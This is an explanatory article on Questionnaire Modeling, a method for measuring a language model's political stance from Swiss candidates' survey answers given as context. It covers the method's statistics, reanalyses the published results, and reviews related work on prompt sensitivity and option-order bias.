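# Estimating a language model's stance from human survey answers given as context

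## Why is it hard to find out where a language model stands?

Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) proposed Questionnaire Modeling in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* because simpler ways of questioning a language model had given unstable results. The method estimates the model's stance, meaning the side it tends to take on a contested question. A researcher shows the model one person's answers to most of a questionnaire and has it predict that person's answer to a remaining question. After repeating this for many people, the researcher averages the predictions and subtracts the share of those people who actually said yes. A positive result means the model predicts more agreement than there was, and a negative result means it predicts less.

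A language model's stance matters because chatbots summarise news, explain policies and help to write opinion pieces, so a consistent slant could reach a great many readers. Asking a model for its stance, as one would ask a person, works badly, partly because of how a model produces an answer.

### How a model answers a question

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is likely after "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but changing "come" to "eat" reverses that. The text the model is given is its context, or prompt, and every probability depends on it. To write a longer reply, the software picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

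A researcher with a yes-or-no question can read the answer the model writes, or compare the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the first word. The probabilities also show how strongly the model leans toward one answer. If "yes" has 30% and "no" has 10%, with the rest spread over other words, researchers usually ignore the other words and count the answer as 75% yes.

Developers build most chatbots in stages. The early stage produces a base model, which has only learned to continue text. If given a question, it may well add another question, because questionnaires often list one question after another. Developers then train the base model further on instructions and conversations, often with people rating the replies, to produce an instruction-tuned model. Researchers would like to compare the stances of the two models to see what the later training changed, but they need a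 form of question that both can answer.

One aid is to put in-context examples in the prompt before the question of interest. An in-context example is a question with its answer filled in, which shows the model what sort of reply should follow. Asking a model for its view without these examples is called zero-shot probing.

### Asking the model directly

Most early work on the politics of language models used zero-shot probing with questionnaires written for people. A popular choice was the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose among four degrees of agreement, with no neutral option, and a weighted sum of their answers places them on an economic left–right axis and a social libertarian–authoritarian one. Other researchers took their questions from voting advice applications, which help voters find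 the party or candidate closest to them. Instruction-tuned models mostly scored left of centre. Such work continues with *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which reports how 66 models answered Smartvote, the Swiss voting advice application.

A language model's answers depend heavily on how it is asked. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed twelve studies that had used the Political Compass and found that ten of them pressed the model to pick one of the four options. When they tried ten models without that pressure, four gave no valid answer to any proposition, and even the most compliant, an early Mistral model, gave one only about three-quarters of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 argued both sides. Pressing the models to choose, in some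 prompts with the words "or I will lose my job", made some comply and others refuse to answer.

Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 did answer almost every time when pressed, and Röttger and colleagues used them to test rewording. They tried ten variants of the prompt with changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as asking for a model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Across these variants, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14, although both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass throughout. Röttger and colleagues also had the models write blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear side. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing in multiple choice to mostly disagreeing in these pieces on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition, so at least one of the two formats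 systematically shifted the answers.

In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) applied a stricter check to models' answers on 239 statements from voting advice questionnaires in seven European countries. They counted a stance as reliable only if it held when they drew thirty replies to the same prompt, paraphrased the statement and swapped the order of the answer labels, and if it reversed when they turned the statement into its opposite. Larger models did much better. On paraphrases, the largest model, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was about as consistent as the students who took the same test, with an agreement score of 0.89 against their 0.90. On negated statements, where a score near −1 means that answers switched sides as they should, it reached only −0.36 against the students' −0.69. The base models gave no reliable answers,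 and the researchers left them out.

Haller and colleagues show both problems in one example. They asked versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, whether it agreed that "Innocent individuals have no need to fear state security measures". They also tried a second wording, which said much the same about a person who has committed no crime. The instruction-tuned version answered "no" to the first wording and "yes" to the second. The base version favoured a word other than "yes" or "no".

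These models are old by now, and even for them the evidence on rewording was mixed. GPT-3.5, whose answers on the Political Compass changed so much, was highly stable in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), which gave it parliamentary motions in several paraphrases. Perhaps a concrete motion leaves less room for interpretation than a slogan. Politically loaded wording still changes current models' answers, however. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) swapped terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" while keeping the policy question the same. Seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, changed sides in 16.9% of the pairs, and three closed models in 4.2%. The closed models differed widely. In multiple choice, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude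 Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%. Loaded terms are not exact synonyms, so some of these changes may be reasonable responses to a different question. But differences in wording don't explain why the open-weight models' multiple-choice and free-text answers fell on the same side in only 70.6% of matched cases.

Whether a model answers also depends on the request. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), five of the six assistants declined to take a position on abortion between 76% and 100% of the time, while GPT declined 7% of the time. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which used political writing tasks before the Swedish election, found refusals in 0.9% of outputs. *MillStone* (2025) explicitly told models to take a stance and met almost no refusals, except from Claude Opus 4, which often declined on the most divisive American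 issues.

Even when a model answers every question, its score can mislead. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass to eight models under 300 combinations of language, wording and format. They calculated that a model which always picks the first option would score about +4.4 on the social axis, which runs from −10 to +10, and so look distinctly authoritarian. Averaged over different option orders, the same model would score zero and look moderate. The case for forced choice is mostly practical. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent basis for comparison that remains feasible over millions of replies. Those are fair reasons to use the format, but they don't make a single score trustworthy.

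### Comparing models with people

The centre of a quiz like the Political Compass depends on how its designers chose to score the answers. According to *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), the main alternative is to compare a model's answers with those of a human population. This requires a representative sample, a group of respondents whom pollsters select so that its make-up matches the population's. The share of the sample that says yes then estimates the share of the population that would. If the sample has too few people from some group, pollsters can give that group's answers more weight.

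*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares nine models with the US public and 60 groups within it. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. For each question, the paper measures how far the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters are from the distribution of human answers. All 60 groups were closer to the public than any model was. Base models were closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, educated and well-off people.

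*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) examined whether the method could support such conclusions. It put 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, and compared their answers with those of about 3.2 million people. Census questions suit this purpose because the balance of human answers varies widely from question to question. People divide almost evenly on sex, but most answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past twelve months. The paper measured this balance by entropy, scaled so that 1 means an even split across all the options and 0 means that everyone gives the same answer.

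The base models showed little of this variety. With the options in their official order, a given model's entropy was much the same whatever the question, and larger models had higher entropy. The suspected cause was the answer letters. To test this, each question was run with its answers in every possible order, or in a large selection of orders where there were too many, while the letters A, B, C stayed in sequence. A model that responded only to content would then choose A no more often than any other letter. The paper defines A-bias as the probability of choosing "A" across all these orders, minus one divided by the number of options. Every model had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in the small models, and instruction tuning did not remove it. With GPT-2, reversing "male" and "female" could change the population the model seemed to represent from one with too many men to one with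 too many women. A-bias is one case of label bias, a preference for some answer label regardless of the question, which can also affect plain "yes" and "no" answers.

Averaging over the orders cancels the preference for a letter. After this averaging, base models' answers were close to an even split for every question and every size of model. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but in general came no nearer to the census. Tuning clearly helped only among the largest models, those with about 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4's answers resembled the human data most, but they were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

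This matters for any claim that a model resembles a particular group, because a model that spreads its answers almost evenly across the options will appear to best match whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern across the populations of the US states, in the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA, and in two international surveys. In the Pew data, people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics had the most even answers in their categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues had singled out as poorly represented, had the least even. Santurkar and colleagues had found that their results held when the options were reshuffled, but this does not rule out evenness as the explanation, because the link between evenness and apparent resemblance appears with or without reshuffling. In the Pew data, three of the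 most heavily trained chat models did not follow the pattern when the options were in their original order.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to current models. The study included nothing newer than GPT-4 and Llama 3, and a question about whether "this person" has given birth, with no person described, gives a model very little to work with. Option order, however, is still a problem. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), flipping the answer scale moved a small model's average answers by about a fifth of the scale's length. *GYROval* (2026) concludes that reshuffling the options is still the only workable remedy when researchers can reach a model only through a company's online service and it returns only text.

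### Borrowing people's answers

Political scientists had meanwhile been writing prompts that did describe someone. In a technique they named silicon sampling, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short first-person backstories based on real survey respondents' records and had it complete a sentence about how each person voted. For 2016, the average probability of a Trump vote was 43.2%, compared with 47.7% among the respondents. In another study, they replaced the backstory with an interview containing eleven of one respondent's answers, and GPT-3 supplied the twelfth. The relationships between answers were close to those in the human data, though the researchers did not expect the model to get each individual right. Later evidence is mixed, according to a review of 25 studies cited in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026). In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026),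 respondents simulated by GPT 5.4 still diverged meaningfully from real ones.

Questionnaire Modeling uses the same partly completed questionnaire for a different purpose. Argyle and colleagues needed the model's predictions to be faithful because they wanted to learn about people, whereas Haller and colleagues want to learn about the model, so they look for where its predictions differ from people's answers. The answered questions are meant to make the model's own answers more stable. After sixty questions that each end in "yes" or "no", even a base model has a clear pattern to continue, and the exact wording of the last question should matter less.

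Sixty answers from a conservative politician, used as examples, will tend to draw a conservative prediction, so the prediction from a single prompt would reflect the politician's views as much as the model's. Haller and colleagues therefore ask the same target question once for each respondent in the sample, each time after that respondent's answers. Some respondents' answers shift the prediction towards yes and others towards no. If the sample is representative, these shifts should average out to the population's balance of opinion, and they attribute any remaining gap to the model.

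## How is the bias score computed?

Questionnaire Modeling starts from a table of survey answers, with one row for each respondent and one column for each question. A cell holds 1 for yes and 0 for no. The researcher picks one column as the target question, hides it, and has the model fill it in row by row from the other answers. The bias score is the average of the model's column minus the average of the respondents' column.

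### The survey answers

Haller and colleagues took their table from Smartvote's questionnaire for the 2023 election of the National Council, the lower chamber of the Swiss parliament. Candidates must answer every question to appear in the site's recommendations to voters (Smartvote, *Frequently asked questions*), so the table has few gaps. Smartvote's staff write new questions for each election and aim for political neutrality and broad coverage (Smartvote, *Questionnaire*).

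The 2023 edition had 60 policy questions, seven general statements of values and eight questions on the federal budget. Haller and colleagues left out the budget questions. The policy questions, on matters such as the retirement age, nuclear power and facial recognition in public places, serve as the in-context examples. Each value statement, such as "In the long term, everyone benefits from a free market economy," serves in turn as the target question. The general definition of the method puts every question except the target into the prompt, but these experiments leave out the other six value statements.

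The respondents are the 192 of the 200 elected candidates who had completed the questionnaire. Haller and colleagues assumed that elected candidates represent the Swiss electorate better than the full set of candidates does, which is open to question. They used Smartvote's official English translation with small edits.

The method needs yes-or-no answers, but Smartvote's scales have more options. On policy questions, candidates could choose "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no", which Haller and colleagues merged into two answers. The value statements had a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. All three levels of agreement became "yes" and all three levels of disagreement became "no". For each statement, Haller and colleagues left out respondents who chose the midpoint.

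Haller and colleagues say that few answers were neutral. Seven statements and 192 respondents would give 1,344 predictions per model, but their result tables contain 1,222, which implies that 122 answers, or 9%, were neutral. The statement that a child does best when one parent stays home full-time seems to have the most missing answers, 28 of 192. Among the remaining respondents, 29.9% agreed. Counting each neutral respondent as half a yes would raise this to 32.8%, so the treatment of neutral answers alone can change the benchmark by about three points.

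### The prompt

Haller and colleagues build one conversation for each pair of politician and target question. Each of the 60 policy questions is a user message that begins with a request to respond with "yes" or "no", and the politician's answer follows as the assistant's reply. The last user message contains the target question, and the reply to it is blank.

The sixty answers appear in the prompt as the assistant's own earlier replies, and the model continues the conversation. The prompt does not describe the politician or include any instruction to imitate anyone. Base models receive the same layout, including the markers that separate messages, although they were not trained for conversation.

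### From word probabilities to a score

Haller and colleagues look at the ten likeliest tokens for the blank reply and add up the variants of each answer, so that "yes", "Yes" and "YES" count together. Any variant outside the ten counts as zero. They then divide the total for "yes" by the combined total for "yes" and "no":

$$\hat p_i = \frac{P_i(\text{yes})}{P_i(\text{yes}) + P_i(\text{no})}$$

Here $P_i(\text{yes})$ is the summed probability of "yes" after the answers of respondent $i$, and $\hat p_i$ is the normalised prediction for that respondent.

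With $A_i$ for the respondent's real answer (1 or 0) and $n$ for the number of respondents, the bias score is

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_i$$

Multiplying by 100 gives percentage points. Personalization accuracy uses the same predictions but turns each into a plain yes or no, $\hat A_i$, according to which answer has the higher probability. It is the share of respondents for whom that answer is right:

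$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : \hat A_i = A_i\,\}$$

A tie counts as "yes". If neither word is among the ten likeliest tokens, the prediction counts as wrong.

These two measures can give different results, as an invented example with four respondents shows. Two said yes to the target question and two said no, so the human share is 50%. The cells give each model's normalised probability of "yes".

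| Model | Respondent 1 (yes) | Respondent 2 (yes) | Respondent 3 (no) | Respondent 4 (no) | Average | Bias score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| B | 95% | 95% | 40% | 40% | 67.5% | +17.5 | 100% |
| C | 49% | 49% | 51% | 51% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | −40 | 50% |

Model B gives the higher probability to every respondent's actual answer, but its bias is positive because it assigns higher probabilities to its yes answers than to its no answers. Model C, based on a footnote example from Haller and colleagues, always puts 51% on the wrong answer. It gets every respondent wrong, but its bias is zero because its errors on the yes and no respondents cancel. A model that put 100% on the wrong answer each time would also score zero. This cancellation depends on the even split between yes and no respondents. If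 three of the four respondents had said yes, Model C's average would be 49.5% against a human share of 75%, and its bias score would be −25.5.

The human share also limits a model's score, which can range from minus that share, if the model always answers no, to 100 minus that share, if it always answers yes. For example, 88.9% of respondents agreed that digitalisation offers significantly more opportunities than risks, so scores on that statement can range from −88.9 to +11.1. A model that answered 50% for everyone would score −38.9 on that statement, but close to zero on one that divides people evenly. When most respondents give the same answer, a large score may therefore reflect the model's uncertainty more than an opinion.

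The score also depends on the temperature, a setting that shifts a model's probability towards the most likely answer when it is low and makes the probabilities more equal when it is high. Haller and colleagues set it to 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. If 60% of respondents said yes and the model gives each of them a 60% chance of yes, its bias is zero. At a temperature near zero, the same model would give each of them almost a 100% chance of yes, and its bias would be about +40. Its accuracy would be 60% in both cases.

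### Rewording the target question

To see how far the score depends on wording, Haller and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write paraphrases of each target question, removed duplicates and kept fifty. They computed a bias score for each paraphrase, using only a tenth of the respondents to save computation, which leaves fewer than twenty people per question. Paraphrase variability is the standard deviation of the fifty scores. The paper prints this formula for it:

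$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} B_k^{\,2}}$$

where $B_k$ is the score for paraphrase $k$ and $K$ is the number of paraphrases. This is not a standard deviation, because it does not subtract the mean. A model that scored −50 on every paraphrase would get a variability of 50, although rewording changed nothing. The usual formula is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(B_k-\bar B\right)^2}$$

with $\bar B$ for the average of the scores, and it would give that model zero.

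The published results evidently come from the usual formula, so the mistake seems to be in the formula as printed. The base version of OLMo, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a bias score of −94.5 on digitalisation and a paraphrase variability of 0.0. Under the printed formula, a variability of 0.0 would require a bias of zero on all fifty paraphrases, which is impossible for a model that never answers yes to a statement most respondents agree with. Anyone who reuses the public code should check which version of the formula it computes.

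The same zero also suggests that Haller and colleagues used the same few respondents for every paraphrase. If they had drawn new ones each time, the human share would have varied across paraphrases, and so would the score of a model that always answers no. Using the same respondents is the better design because it prevents differences between people from affecting a measure of the effect of wording.

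### When the provider hides the probabilities

Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can see all its probabilities, but through a company's online service they see only what the company chooses to return. Haller and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 405B through Together, a company that hosts open-weight models, and its service reported a probability only for the token the model had produced. They therefore used forced completions, submitting the same prompt once with "yes" fixed as the answer and once with "no", and recording the answer's probability each time. Forcing also avoids the cut-off at ten tokens, because even a very unlikely answer receives a probability.

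Services that host open-weight models still report the top tokens at each step, which the method needs. The documentation for LangChain, a library for building software on language models, lists a setting for how many top tokens to report for two such services, Together and Fireworks.

Getting token probabilities is harder with the newest closed models. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, describes an option to request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. But according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, this works only when the model's reasoning, the text it writes to work through a problem before replying, is switched off. Reasoning can be switched off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The feature has also been unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers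 found that several GPT-5 models returned the probability of the chosen token but produced an error when asked for two or more alternatives.

In the Google forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked why the probabilities had disappeared and was told that the 3.x models intentionally no longer return them. Anthropic's *Release notes* list limits on other controls. Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject a request that sets the temperature or supplies the beginning of the model's reply, and users cannot switch off reasoning in Claude Opus 5.5.

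The remaining option is to send the same prompt several times and count how often the model answers yes. For models that reason before answering, this is arguably the better measure anyway. The probability of "yes" after one piece of reasoning depends on that reasoning's conclusion, and only repeated sampling averages over the different lines of reasoning the model might produce.

Sampling adds noise, but less than one might fear, because the bias score averages over many respondents. With $m$ replies for each of $n$ respondents, the extra standard error is

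$$\sqrt{\frac{\overline{\hat p(1-\hat p)}}{n\,m}}$$

where the bar denotes the average over respondents. In the worst case every prediction is 50%. With 179 respondents, one reply each would then add an error of 3.7 points, and ten replies each would add 1.2. Confident predictions add much less. The price of ten replies is 1,790 requests for a single target question, each with sixty answered questions in it, and OpenAI's newer models reject the setting that once returned several replies to one request.

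Scores obtained in different ways may not be comparable. *QSTN* (2025), which presents software for giving questionnaires to language models, analysed 40 million simulated survey answers and found that both the prompt and the method of extracting answers affected how well the models matched people. Comparing two models is safest when the researcher extracts their answers with the same method, even if one model allows a better one.

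### How uncertain is a score?

Haller and colleagues report a standard error for every bias score. It estimates how much the score would typically vary between samples of the same number of respondents. For the free-market statement, the reported error is 3.6 points for all the Llama models and for GPT-3.5, although their scores range from −6.9 to +29.4. Such different sets of predictions are unlikely to all be equally uncertain.

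The printed errors appear to describe only the uncertainty of the human share and leave out the model's predictions. The printed percentages fit 179 usable respondents, of whom 111 (62.0%) agreed. The standard error of a share $p$ among $n$ respondents is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which here gives $\sqrt{0.62 \times 0.38/179}$, or 3.6 points. This matches the printed error, and the same calculation reproduces these models' errors on the other six statements.

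That matters because each prediction belongs to a particular respondent, so the two columns of the table are paired. The bias score is the average of $n$ differences, $d_i = \hat p_i - A_i$, and its standard error should come from the spread of those differences:

$$SE = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}, \qquad s_d^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\hat p) + \mathrm{Var}(A) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat p, A)$$

The last term, the covariance, is large when the model predicts yes for the people who said yes. In the invented example, the answers vary between 0 and 100%, but Model A's differences from them are only −20, −10, +20 and +10 points. With a different sample of people, an accurate model's average prediction would change along with the human share, so the gap between them would stay much the same.

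Haller and colleagues do not print the individual differences, but their accuracy figures allow an estimate. If a model's predictions are mostly close to 0 or 100%, a correct one has a squared difference near 0 and a wrong one has a squared difference near 1. The average squared difference is then about the share of wrong predictions, and

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-\text{Accuracy}-\text{Bias}^2}{n}}$$

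The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B has a bias score of +4.2 on the free-market statement and an accuracy of 95.5%, which means eight wrong predictions out of 179. The formula gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, though it might be nearer 2 if many of the correct predictions were hesitant. With the printed standard error of 3.6, the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +11, so a reader would see no clear bias. With a standard error of 1.5, it runs from about +1 to +7, so the model does seem to predict too much agreement. If the predictions were confident, a score of +4.2 would require all or nearly all of the eight mistakes to be false yeses, which also suggests a bias toward agreement.

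But this holds for one wording of the statement. Across the fifty paraphrases, the same model's score had a standard deviation of 7.0 points, so another wording could easily turn the small positive bias into a negative one. Adding respondents would not reduce this uncertainty, but averaging the score over all fifty paraphrases would reduce it to about one point, if the paraphrases are a fair sample of the ways to word the statement.

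The printed errors can also be too small. When a model's predictions vary widely from person to person but correlate weakly with people's real answers, they add noise with little covariance to offset it. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the statement that the innocent have nothing to fear from state security measures, the approximation gives an error of 4.9 points instead of the printed 3.7. The correction makes no practical difference here because the score is +31.5.

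Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version requires another standard error. Both versions predict answers for the same respondents, so the human answers cancel when we subtract one bias score from the other. The result is the average difference between the two models' predictions, and its standard error depends only on how that difference varies across respondents. The printed errors reflect only the human answers, so they can't show whether tuning changed a score.

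The summary figures have a similar problem. For each model, Haller and colleagues average the absolute values of the seven bias scores. For the tuned Llama 70B, this gives 9.4, with a reported error of 5.2. That error matches the standard error of the signed scores, whereas the standard error of the absolute values would be about 3.7. An average of absolute values is also above zero for an unbiased model, because random deviations in either direction count as positive.

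All these standard errors are calculated as if the respondents were a random sample from a larger population. The 192 respondents are nearly the whole National Council, so little sampling error remains if the Council is the reference population. If the reference population is the Swiss electorate, the politicians are not a random sample of it, and no standard error accounts for the difference between them and the voters.

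### Missing predictions

OLMo's score on digitalisation, −94.5, is impossible if it includes all respondents. Since 88.9% of them agreed, the lowest possible score is −88.9. Haller and colleagues report that the base version of OLMo always answered no. That should have produced a score of −88.9 and an accuracy of 11.1%, the share of respondents who disagreed, but the printed accuracy is 4.1%.

The most likely explanation is that the bias score leaves out some unusable predictions. When neither "yes" nor "no" is among the ten most likely tokens, both probabilities count as zero, so the normalised prediction is zero divided by zero. Haller and colleagues count this case as an error when they compute accuracy, but they state no rule for the bias score. Much statistical software skips undefined values when it computes an average.

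The numbers fit this account closely. An accuracy of 4.1% corresponds to 7 correct predictions among 171 respondents. If 44 of the 171 had no usable prediction, 127 would remain, the 7 who disagreed and 120 who agreed. A model that always answers no would then score −120/127, or −94.5. The standard error of a share of 120 in 127 is 2.0 points, matching the printed figure. The same reconstruction works for the other six statements and implies that about 28% of the base model's predictions were missing. This is an inference from published totals, but so many matches would be hard to explain by chance.

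The effect is greatest for the statement on stay-at-home parenting. OLMo's base version scores −5.4, which looks almost unbiased, although a model that always answers no should score −29.9. In the reconstruction, 52 of the 164 predictions are missing, including those for 43 of the 49 respondents who agreed with the statement but only 9 of the 115 who disagreed. Dropping them removed most of the agreement from the human share, which in turn removed most of the measured bias.

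The tuned version of OLMo has the same problem on state security, where its score of −68.1 is lower than is possible with the full sample. The Llama models and GPT-3.5 seem unaffected, since their printed errors are consistent with the full number of respondents.

A researcher can guard against this by reporting how many predictions are missing and computing the score twice, once with every missing prediction set to no and once with every one set to yes. For OLMo's base version on digitalisation, the score ranges from −88.9 to −63.2, so it is strongly negative whatever the missing answers would have been. On parenting, it ranges from −29.9 to +1.8, so the model could have a large negative bias or none.

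## Do the human answers make the measurement steadier?

Real survey answers make the bias score less sensitive to wording, but the benefit is clear only in the largest model Haller and colleagues tested. In the small models, random answers worked about as well.

### The paraphrase test

Haller and colleagues ran the fifty paraphrases of each target question under three conditions: with the politicians' real answers in the prompt, with random "yes" or "no" answers to the same sixty questions, and with no examples. The table shows paraphrase variability in percentage points for the instruction-tuned models, averaged over the seven target questions.

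| Model | Zero-shot | Random answers | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| OLMo 7B | 37.4 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |

For Llama 8B, random answers lower the variability by 6.8 points, and real answers lower it by another 0.3. A standard deviation from fifty paraphrases is uncertain by roughly a tenth of its value, so the 0.3-point difference is negligible. For the 405B model, random answers lower the variability by 10.2 points, and real answers lower it by another 8.4. Neither kind of answer lowers GPT-3.5's variability much.

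The averages hide large differences between questions. These are the figures for the 405B model:

| Target question | Zero-shot | Random answers | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State security | 37.7 | 31.9 | 26.1 |
| Free market | 44.0 | 14.3 | 5.3 |
| Redistribution | 39.4 | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| Stay-at-home parenting | 22.9 | 18.6 | 3.5 |
| Digitalisation | 46.9 | 36.6 | 38.4 |
| Punishing criminals | 1.0 | 16.3 | 4.6 |
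| Environment | 18.6 | 9.0 | 1.5 |

Wording now has almost no effect on redistribution but still has a large effect on digitalisation. The standard deviation of 38.4 there is what we would see if about 18% of the rewordings changed a confident "yes" to a confident "no" for every respondent.

With real answers in the prompt, the three Llama models and GPT-3.5 all varied by 28 points or more on digitalisation and by 26 or more on state security. The paraphrases may be part of the reason. Haller and colleagues describe no check that GPT-3.5's paraphrases kept the original meaning. The digitalisation statement includes the phrase "significantly more opportunities than risks", and a paraphrase that dropped "significantly" would be easier to agree with. Some of the measured variability could then be a reasonable response to a different statement.

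Punishing criminals is a different kind of exception, because zero-shot probing was steadier than Questionnaire Modeling for all three Llama models and GPT-3.5. With zero-shot probing, the 405B model had a variability of 1.0, which means it gave practically the same answer to every rewording. When a model's default answer is that stable, adding people's answers can only make it vary more.

The comparison with zero-shot probing also makes the other two conditions look somewhat steadier than they are. Without examples, every respondent's prompt is identical, so each paraphrase yields a single prediction, whereas with examples it yields an average over nearly twenty different prompts. If a rewording changes the prediction for only some respondents, the average moves less than a single prediction would. Computing the variability separately for each respondent would show how much of the gain comes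 from this averaging, but the published tables don't include it.

### Why random answers help

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) concluded that examples help a language model mainly by showing which answers are possible, what kind of text to expect and what format to follow. They tested six models with up to 175 billion parameters, putting sixteen solved examples of a classification or multiple-choice task in the prompt. Replacing the correct answers with random ones lowered performance by no more than about five points. Replacing the answer words with unrelated English words lowered it much more, by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the answer itself.

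Random answers to a political questionnaire supply all of that, including the words "yes" and "no". In zero-shot probing, these words were usually not among the ten most likely tokens for the Llama and OLMo base models. Sixty examples are probably more than necessary for this purpose, since Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight.

Learning from the content of the answers seems to require a larger model. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished recognising a familiar task from learning a new one. They isolated recognition by giving the examples random answers, and learning by consistently replacing each answer with an arbitrary symbol, such as a number, so that a model could succeed only by working out from the examples what the symbols stood for. Accuracy with random answers barely changed with model size or the number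 of examples. Accuracy with symbols rose with both, but small models gained almost nothing from extra examples.

This fits the paraphrase results. A model has to learn an individual politician's opinions from the prompt. Once the 405B model has learned from sixty answers that a respondent wants lower taxes and less regulation, the exact wording of a statement about free markets has less effect on its answer. The 8B model may learn little more than the format from the same sixty answers. This explanation is a conjecture, because Min and colleagues and Pan and colleagues measured accuracy, not steadiness under rewording.

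### How earlier answers affect the next one

Examples can also bias a model towards certain labels. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt, answers near its end, and words that were common in its training text. Nearly 90% of the predictions were negative when the last example was negative, even though three-quarters of the examples were positive.

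The order of the examples can therefore matter a lot. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) arranged four labelled film-review snippets in all 24 possible orders. Depending on the order, a model's accuracy on new snippets ranged from about chance to over 85%. Adding examples raised accuracy but didn't remove the variation, and an order that worked well for one model could fail with another. In most of the failures, the model gave nearly every snippet the same label.

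Newer models are less erratic. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested fifteen models, including GPT-5 nano, and found that accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.0 points when they reordered the examples and 2.3 points when they used different ones. But stable accuracy does not guarantee a stable bias score. If a new order replaces ten false noes with ten false yeses, accuracy stays the same and the bias score rises.

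Haller and colleagues directly tested how the order of the examples affects the bias score. They shuffled the sixty examples six times, keeping the original last example in place in three of the shuffles. They also removed 25%, 50% or 75% of the examples at random, once with the last example kept and once with a different one at the end. In both experiments, the last example strongly influenced the score. Removing examples seemed to shift scores more than shuffling did, but this could be due to the shorter prompt or the different selection of questions. The experiment can't separate these causes because it used only one random selection for each setting.

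Averaging over respondents may not cancel the influence of the last example, because every prompt ends with the same question, whether Switzerland should return to a strict interpretation of neutrality. If most politicians answered no and the model tends to repeat the last answer, the scores for all seven target questions would be too low, and adding more respondents would not help.

Shuffling the examples afresh for each respondent would spread this effect over all sixty questions without extra computation. The argument for a fixed order is that it matches the questionnaire, and question order affects people's answers too. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of Americans called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% when asked about Al Gore first. But there is little reason to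 expect order to affect a model in the same way as it affects the respondents.

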